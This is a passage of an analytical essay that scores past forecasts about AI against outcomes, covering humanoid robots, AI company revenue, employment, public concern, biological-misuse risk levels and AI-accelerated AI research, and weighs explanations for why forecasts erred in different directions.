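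In 2025, Brooks added a forecast that robots in practical use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because he allows that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic, and he hasn't said what a robot would have to do to prove him wrong. A specific test, such as threading a needle or buttoning a shirt in a given time, would have made the forecast much more useful.

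His account is most useful for distinguishing demonstrations from products. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoid companies publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but use remote operators whenever they show this in person. Their plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. Unlike a live audience, people watching a video may see only the best of many attempts. If companies would not risk showing an autonomous robot to a live audience, their robots were probably not reliable enough to sell as autonomous.

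### What companies promised

Elon Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, resemble his forecasts for robotaxis. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would build several thousand that year and that they would be doing useful things by year's end. A year later he said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. In March, Fortune (2026) described the robots as logging paid hours in those factories and reported that Musk was aiming to sell them to the public by the end of 2027.

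Brooks cites the head of another humanoid company as expecting the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. This is the boldest target still open. Market researchers' counts of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 range from roughly 13,000 to 18,000. Even if every humanoid shipped from now on went to an American home, shipments would have to more than triple every year to reach the target.

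Analysts have also made forecasts that now look too low. In April 2025, RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* forecast worldwide shipments of just over 40,000 in 2032, which would take growth of only about 15% a year from the 2025 level. It also forecast revenue of $2 billion in 2032. The newer forecast in Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* is more than seven times as high for a date only three years later. Revenue would have to almost double every year from 2032 to 2035 for both forecasts to be right, so analysts have probably become more optimistic.

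Humanoids are currently used mostly in academic research and entertainment, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue report*, so rising shipments do not mean that humanoids are replacing workers. Fortune cites a forecast that warehouses, carmakers and other manufacturers will account for 72% of installations by 2027, which would require a rapid change in who is buying. Fortune itself expects household humanoids only in the 2040s.

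Many people in the industry share these doubts. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which the head of Weave Robotics compared current humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Nautilus reports that at a debate with about 3,000 people who work in robotics, 80% said robots would not replace human workers soon. "Soon" is too vague to score, but the vote suggests that the executives' targets don't represent the view of the field.

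Forecasts for ordinary industrial robots have attracted less attention and been more accurate. Deloitte predicted in 2020 that sales would grow slowly, and they have stayed at about 500,000 robots a year since 2021. Deloitte is evaluating its own forecast, but the sales figures support it.

Most forecasts by independent groups have not yet resolved. In July 2026, Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost about $20,000 by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had a recent survey wave on robotics, but most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040. Even LEAP's slow scenario for 2030 had robots loading dishwashers in some homes. That conflicts less with Brooks's dates than it may seem, because a robot can load a dishwasher without being able to climb stairs.

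Even after robots become capable, production could delay their widespread use by years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask what would happen if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, but companies would have to build each robot, whereas they can copy software at once.

### Why hands lag behind legs

Engineers can rely mostly on simulation to teach a robot to run, because a simulator can model a foot striking firm ground fairly well and a simulated robot can fall millions of times without breaking. Handling cloth, cables and soft packaging is harder to simulate. These materials can bend in many ways, and small errors in the simulated friction at a fingertip can make a grip fail in reality, so robots that handle them need much more practice in the physical world.

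Robots also need a sense of touch. A person folding a shirt can feel whether they have picked up one layer of cloth or two, while a robot that relies on cameras often can't see the point of contact because its fingers are in the way. Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He also argues, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. As of January 2026, he had seen no company show a robot hand grasping things out of sight, or holding and manipulating several small objects at once, as people do routinely.

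The shortage of data may be easier to fix. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists the role of data among the most important current developments in robotics. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of recorded hand movements and forces exists. A company that paid 100 people to steer robots for 2,000 hours a year each would collect 200,000 hours of practice annually. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would collect as much in two and a half days, but customers won't buy that many robots until they are useful.

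Makers have begun to get around this problem by selling humanoids for training and data collection, which analysts now treat as a separate market. If that works, robots' ability to handle objects could improve as suddenly as their running did between the two Beijing races, and forecasts based on the past decade's slow progress would be too low. The demonstrations in unfamiliar homes are an early sign that more varied data helps.

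Prices have fallen more clearly. The 2025 shipment forecast implied an average price of about $50,000 per humanoid in 2032. By 2026, forecasters on Metaculus noted that many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, and credited Chinese mass production for the fall. The cheapest humanoids tend to be small and weak, so price comparisons exaggerate how affordable a useful one has become.

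Safety has improved less. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that used the motors as brakes. He thinks a comparable solution may be possible for legs, but nobody has invented it yet. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that humanoids still lack established regulations and industry standards, which will matter most in homes, where the surroundings are least predictable.

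Many makers are responding with lighter robots. Brooks estimates that the danger from a falling humanoid rises with roughly the cube of its weight, so one half as heavy is about an eighth as dangerous. But a robot that light can't carry much, and it can't help an elderly person out of bed, one of the main jobs its makers say it is for.

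## Revenue, jobs and misuse

Forecasters have found AI's effects on the world harder to predict than its test scores, and their predictions have been both too high and too low. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect powerful AI soon, but useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Employment has so far fit that pattern, but revenue has not.

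### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this error came from the questionnaire's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, closing $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest of the gap arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold. Epoch AI attributes even less of the gap to the starting figure, because many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue only to double or triple.

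Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue at the end of the year. For a growing company, the total would be lower. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, only two clearly used total revenue, nine clearly used annualised revenue, and the rest didn't make clear which they used. Eli Lifland also pointed out that anyone who simply multiplied the survey's starting figure would have got an annualised answer anyway.

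Anthropic accounts for more than half of the remaining shortfall. If each company had tripled its revenue, OpenAI would have reached $16.5 billion and Anthropic $2.7 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their actual revenue at about $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. Extending the past trend would not have helped much, because their combined revenue had grown only about threefold in 2024 and growth then sped up, although it usually slows as companies get bigger.

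The table compares the AI Digest forecast with the forecasts in *AI 2027* and one that the forecasting company FutureSearch made in early 2025. All figures are annualised.

| Forecaster | Company and date | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
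| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, 31 October 2026) |
| FutureSearch | OpenAI, mid-2027 | $39 billion | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) |

*AI 2027* was close on revenue for 2025 but too low for 2026. The scenario has the leading company's revenue roughly tripling each year, so it would reach $81 billion around spring 2027. Anthropic reached that figure about six months earlier.

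The size of that lead depends on how revenue is counted. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure sharply. It rose by about 14% in October. Multiplying Anthropic's ordinary accounting revenue for July to September by four gives $68 billion instead of $81 billion. You and Bye note that Anthropic also counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud provider, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. But the $81 billion figure would have to fall by about a third to reach the scenario's $55 billion.

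The lead is smaller for the full calendar year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company would take in $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If its fourth quarter only matches its third, it will finish the year at about $50 billion.

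Dean used OpenAI's past revenue to project that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach $50 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was at roughly that level at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). But its revenue had barely grown in two months and was about 20% below what the company had expected. People inside OpenAI had the best information and still overestimated its growth, in a year when outsiders underestimated the industry's.

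FutureSearch was wrong about the timing and perhaps about the source of the money. OpenAI passed $39 billion by August 2026, about ten months earlier than FutureSearch had forecast, though still within its 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. At the time of the forecast, most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions, and FutureSearch expected competition to keep pushing down the prices programmers pay for access to models. You and Bye think the 2026 surge came largely from coding agents, which became good enough to attract heavy use around the end of 2025. They warn that this could be a single burst of growth, like the one after ChatGPT's release.

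Revenue is strong evidence against Patel's saying. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost anyone else, and compared with its predictions, AI became useful, or at least worth paying for, faster than it became impressive. The best score on SWE-bench Verified fell well short of the forecast in 2025, and time horizons fell behind even the corrected forecast in 2026. Revenue slightly beat the forecast in the first year and passed it early in the second.

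Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because a company can increase it by selling below cost. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, nearly as much as its annualised revenue. Its customers might buy less if prices had to cover all its spending. This objection applies less to Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion between July and September, after an operating profit the quarter before.

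### Jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about ten years from the start of medical school, so his advice implied that hospitals would need few new radiologists by about 2026.

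Instead, hospitals have struggled to find enough radiologists. In *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), Mousa reported that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be much worse.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim holds up better, since AI can match radiologists at spotting many specific problems. But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, choose and supervise scans, and teach. Faster reading can even increase demand for radiologists,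 because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

Company leaders have made similar forecasts about office work. In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, said that most outsourced programmers in India would be gone within a year or two. Two years later India's technology industry employed more than five million people, and its workforce had grown. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office staff, or about 7,800 people, within five years. In May 2025 he said that AI had replaced a couple of hundred human-resources workers and that IBM's total employment had risen. His forecast runs until 2028, but after two years the replacements were far behind an even pace.

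It is also too early to judge the boldest forecast. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The US rate was then about 4%. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon has said that AI will eliminate jobs. Neither statement can be scored because neither includes a date or a number.

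Economists expect much smaller changes than Amodei does, even if AI improves very quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would also put about 10 million Americans out of work, but by 2030.

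On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would match the survey's moderate or rapid scenario, so they were not simply doubtful about the technology. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed over the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they differed over when it would arrive. High benchmark scores therefore can't resolve the disagreement about jobs.

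Early studies give mixed evidence on whether AI has reduced employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, according to Karger and colleagues. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, the decline should be larger at employers that use it.

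Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports the largest estimate so far. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers traced the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

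The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that employers would have added if the old trend had continued, so the total depends on which years the researchers used to draw that trend. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the main cause, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do only short tasks by itself. Many companies had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and then cut back as interest rates rose. AI may have become a larger cause since then, but a national total can't separate its effect from those of other causes. Comparing similar employers that did and did not adopt AI, as the Danish study did, would be a better test.

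Even if AI caused the entire gap, the effect would be far smaller than Amodei forecast, because adding 1.5 million people to the unemployed would raise the US rate by less than one percentage point. His deadline is about three and a half years away, so he could still be right, but unemployment would have to rise much faster from now on.

AI companies' revenue can grow fast while job losses stay small, because that revenue is still tiny compared with what employers pay workers. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion would pay 1.3 million office workers $100,000 each. About 160 million people work in the United States alone, and many of the two companies' customers are abroad or use AI for things they would never have paid a person to do. Job losses could be much larger if each dollar spent on AI replaced several dollars of wages, but revenue figures alone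 don't show whether it does.

### Public concern

AI Digest's respondents also expected the public to worry more about AI than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The result was 0.625%. In a poll of 1,000 people, that is about six people instead of the expected 20.

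Epoch AI reports that some of the respondents who forecast more than 5% thought AI's effects on jobs would alarm people. These respondents overestimated the effects on jobs, which led them to forecast too high a figure. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

The poll is a poor measure of how much people worry about AI because it counts only each person's main concern. Someone who is anxious about AI but more anxious about prices isn't counted as worried about AI, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "unemployment". The forecast was too high for the question asked, but the poll result doesn't show that most Americans were unconcerned about AI.

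### Biological misuse

People who expected fast progress on benchmarks were too cautious in forecasting the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise these levels during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons question.

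Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "high" level for weapons if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected neither. They were probably right about the first, but Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong about the second, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

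This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. OpenAI first applied the "high" level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, and said this was a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The survey question was about the level OpenAI assigned, so a precaution was enough for a Yes. The AI Futures Project likewise judged the *AI 2027* scenario's prediction about biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. These decisions reflect the companies' concerns and don't measure how much their models helped anyone.

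Biosecurity experts more clearly underestimated AI on a test of knowledge. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The median expert expected this in about 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. It scored about 44% on the test, while virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their expertise.

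The same experts thought that AI this capable would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. It is too early to tell whether they were right, because even at 1.5% a year, there would be about a 98% chance of no such epidemic in the 20 months since o3's release.

A laboratory trial provides more direct evidence about whether AI helps beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

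The test score and the trial result are compatible because they measure different things. On the test, a specialist has already identified the problem and described it precisely, and the AI only has to answer. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may not know which details to report. The test also compares AI with expert virologists, while the trial compares beginners who have AI with beginners who can search the web. AI could give better advice than any virologist and still add little for a beginner whose main problem is carrying out the work by hand.

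The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.6 includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The trial tested only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

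The evidence on misuse gives Patel's saying some support. AI passed the virology test about five years earlier than experts expected, but had no clear effect on what beginners could do. That support is limited to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate.

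## Why the errors run in different directions

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI in language and mathematics, overestimated driverless cars and humanoid robots, and erred in both directions elsewhere. The table below counts each group's answer to each question as one forecast. The counts include tasks that AI has achieved or that have passed their median date, so they are approximate.

| Domain | Main forecasters | Typical error | Resolved forecasts | Feasibility or deployment |
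|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and mathematics | Contest entrants, superforecasters, AI researchers | Underestimate, by up to 38 points on a test within a year and by decades on research mathematics | About 40 | Feasibility |
| Software and computer use | Survey respondents, expert panels | Mixed for 2025, underestimate for 2026 | About 15 | Feasibility |
| Games | AI researchers, game programmers | Underestimate by a few years for Go and Atari, overestimate by 30 years for chess | About 15 | Feasibility |
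| Driverless cars and humanoids | Company leaders | Overestimate, usually by years | Just over 20 | Deployment |
| Driverless cars | AI researchers, one sceptic | Mixed; too early to say for trucks | About 4 | Both |
| Robots | AI researchers | Overestimate by 2 to 5 years so far for hands, underestimate by 2 for running | 3 | Feasibility |
| AI companies' revenue | Survey respondents, scenario writers | Underestimate, by up to half | About 5 | Deployment |
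| Jobs and public concern | Company leaders, an AI pioneer, survey respondents | Overestimate | 3 | Deployment |
| Biological misuse | Survey respondents, biosecurity experts | Underestimate, by about 5 years on a test of knowledge | 2 | Feasibility |

Several rows use only a few forecasts, and about four advances account for most of the errors in language and mathematics. That is too little evidence to prove any explanation right, though one clear exception is enough to show that an explanation is incomplete.

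An explanation of a forecasting error has to account for both the forecast and the outcome. Robot hands are late because they are hard to build, but forecasters could have allowed for that difficulty, so it doesn't explain why they expected the hands sooner.

### Who made the forecasts

Most of the forecasts that put driverless cars too early came from people who were selling them, while academics and superforecasters made many of the forecasts that put progress in language and mathematics too late. Most of the support for the claim that driverless cars arrived later than predicted comes from the company leaders' forecasts.

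Differences in who made the predictions can't explain the whole contrast, though, because researchers from the same population forecast every kind of task in the 2016 survey. AI beat their forecasts in mathematics, code and science, even on the strict count, but fell short of them in games and robotics. AI Digest's respondents also erred in both directions, expecting too little revenue and too much public concern.

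A forecaster's general view of AI seems to matter little over a single year. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the later group was only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so they can forecast high scores without contradicting themselves.

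Sellers do not always promise too much, either. Waymo passed its target of ten cities in 2026, and OpenAI's researchers did not expect their model to solve any of the Millennium Prize problems. Commercial interest probably distorted forecasts most in 2016 and 2017, when executives had little evidence to check their predictions against.

### Best scores and reliable services

Sarma and colleagues divide forecasts by whether they concern what AI can do, where people use it, or how it changes society. Brooks likewise separates the speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy. He thinks people often go wrong by assuming all four speeds are the same.

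A benchmark record needs only one lab to succeed, whereas a service needs many things to go right. Suppose ten labs each have an independent 20% chance of reaching some score this year. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Now suppose a taxi service must overcome ten obstacles, such as snow, roadworks and regulators, and has an independent 80% chance of overcoming each. The probability that it overcomes all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. Someone who judges by a typical lab and a typical obstacle will therefore underestimate the chance of the record and overestimate the chance of the service. Real labs copy one another and obstacles are related, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

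This explanation fits the tests, the robotaxis and the jobs, but not laundry and Lego, where the researchers were asked only about feasibility and still gave dates that were too early. It also doesn't fit revenue, which depends on customers but grew faster than forecast.

Revenue may be an exception because many customers don't need reliability. A programmer can benefit from a tool that is wrong one time in five if the errors are easy to catch, whereas one error in five thousand would be too many for a passenger in a self-driving car. The seriousness of a mistake may therefore predict delays better than the distinction between feasibility and deployment does.

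### Whether a computer can check the answer

Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

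Automatic checking helps to explain the errors on the Mathematical Olympiad and FrontierMath, because forecasters in 2021 or 2022 could hardly have allowed for a training method that AI companies had not yet used on this scale. It doesn't explain why AI wrote good school essays earlier than forecast, since no computer can reliably grade an essay. Chess is an even clearer exception, because a computer can check who has won, yet Herbert Simon's forecast was 30 years too early.

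Forecasters who knew about reinforcement learning sometimes expected too much from it. Labs greatly expanded its use in 2025, but progress on programming tasks still fell short of what Greenblatt had thought possible. Forecasters now consider whether a task can be checked automatically, so this is a better guide to where AI will improve than to whether it will beat the forecasts.

Tasks with clear right answers are good for training AI and also make good forecasting questions. Few people forecast whether AI will choose fruitful research directions, because nobody could easily settle the question. The record therefore overrepresents the tasks that AI learns fastest, which probably makes progress look more surprising than it would across a fair sample of human work.

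### Moravec's observation and the shortage of data

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or board games far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He suggested that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

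The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have made the mistake he warned about. They expected AI to master laundry, then Lego, then a school essay, the Putnam mathematics contest and finally publishable theorems, which is roughly how people would rank the tasks from easiest to hardest. AI has since done the last three but not the first two. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one accounts for both the forecasts that were too late in mathematics and those that were too early in robotics.

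Moravec's paradox works less well as an explanation within robotics. Running is a movement task, yet robots managed it earlier than forecast. Hardware alone can't explain why other physical tasks came late, because a running robot also needs motors, joints and batteries. A shortage of data fits better, since robots can learn to run in simulation far better than they can learn to handle cloth. Plentiful data also explains why some perceptual tasks came early, such as transcribing accented speech in a noisy place. Children understand speech easily, which by Moravec's reasoning should make it hard for machines, but developers had huge stores of recordings to train on.

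Driving is harder to classify. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much driving developers could add at each stage.

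The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, AI learns too little from each hour of practice, which better methods could fix. But a teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning to see and move. And a car that learned in twenty hours would still need millions of miles of testing to show that it crashes less often than people do. Faster learning would therefore shorten development much more than testing.

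### Money and computing power

Extra money clearly upset Nick Bostrom's forecast for Go, which didn't allow for a company as rich as DeepMind joining in.

Forecasters have not generally underestimated computing power, however. In the 2019 Metaculus tournament, they overestimated progress on the computing questions and underestimated it on the benchmarks. The computing forecasts in *AI 2027* were mostly on schedule in 2025, but its coding forecast was too high. Driverless cars are another exception, since companies spent heavily on them and still missed their target dates by years.

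Money matters more to the error on revenue, and part of that error may come from adding companies' revenues together. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Because Anthropic was growing faster, its share of the total would rise, and the total's growth would speed up even if neither company's did.

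At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion. If OpenAI's had grown 3.5-fold and Anthropic's tenfold, they would have reached about $19 billion and $9 billion a year later, and the $28 billion total would have been close to the actual result. Todd calculated those growth rates after 2025, so nobody could have been this exact in advance. But someone who forecast each company separately would probably have come much closer than AI Digest's respondents did.

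### Tests that attract effort

Researchers usually publish a benchmark because current models do badly on it. Companies then compete to raise the score, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which can lead forecasters to predict too little or too much progress.

Even if AI improves at a constant rate, forecasts that assume equal yearly gains in its score can be too low early on and too high later. Suppose its odds of answering correctly triple every year. A score that starts at 2% will rise to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83% and 94% in successive years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 6% and expects four more points a year will forecast 18% for the year it reaches 62%. Someone who sees it rise from 62% to 83% and expects the same gain the next year will forecast a perfect score, but it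 will reach only 94%.

The 2022 round of Jacob Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 AI Digest survey fit this fairly well. Together they produced eight median forecasts of percentage scores. The five forecasts below 65% were all too low, though the one for FrontierMath was only slightly so. Of the three above 70%, two were too high and one was slightly too low. Hypermind's later forecast for the MMLU exams is an exception, because it was above 70% and still far too low.

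Lack of effort can also explain why some milestones came later than forecast, since few labs cared about improving results on Angry Birds or Lego. But the choice of tasks can't explain the largest errors. The 2016 survey included both theorems and laundry because machines could do neither, and only the theorems came early. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, long before anyone could have chosen it because language models couldn't prove it.

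### Do people and institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as fixed, and want research into how to speed up trials safely.

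Their view fits the evidence on jobs. AI can match radiologists at many specific readings, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. It also fits the slow approval of robotaxis, but it does little to explain why robots have been late to fold laundry in laboratories, where institutions don't slow them down. Of AI's effects, revenue fits the view least well, since customers have changed their spending very quickly.

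The AI Futures Project argues that the keenest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy complicated software, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories. The doctors' behaviour shows that AI use can spread quickly, though the radiologists' experience suggests that replacing people takes longer.

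A stronger reply concerns the AI companies themselves, which can adopt their own models at once. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, bases it on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. She argues that the researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two:

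1. A lab's models improve through extra computing power and through better methods. If better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore become 4 to 9 times as productive.
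3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold gain, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

If better models keep speeding up work on their successors, the gains could compound. Slow institutions would then delay AI's effects on the rest of society without slowing AI itself. They might later face much more capable systems than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

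The evidence for the starting point is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

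Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which is where the two sides disagree most. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan adds that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress. At many software companies, he says, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet teams release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

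Neither side's case is complete. Narayanan's comparison is with ordinary software companies, while METR measured the models that Anthropic's researchers produced, which is closer to what Cotra needs to show. Her argument is also slightly stronger because the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubling on well-defined tasks doesn't show that AI can take over choosing what to research, which compounding would eventually require.

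### Comparisons that would settle more

The 2016 researchers made opposite errors in different domains, so differences between forecasters can't fully explain the pattern. Robots that can run show that physical hardware doesn't always cause delay. The remaining explanations are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. Mathematics and coding have plentiful data, automatic checking, rich sponsors and popular benchmarks, while laundry has little of any of these.

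A better test would ask the same forecasters about tasks that differ in one respect at a time, such as these:

| | A computer can check success | People must judge success |
|---|---|---|
| On a computer | Prove a stated theorem | Design an AI evaluation that researchers find useful |
| In the physical world | Assemble a Lego set | Care for an elderly person at home |

If automatic checking matters most, forecasters should underestimate progress on both tasks in the left-hand column. If the physical world matters most, they should overestimate progress on both tasks in the bottom row. The Lego result supports the second explanation so far, since a camera could check the finished model and forecasters still expected success too early. But few labs have tried the Lego task, so the test would need several tasks of each kind and a record of how much effort went into each.

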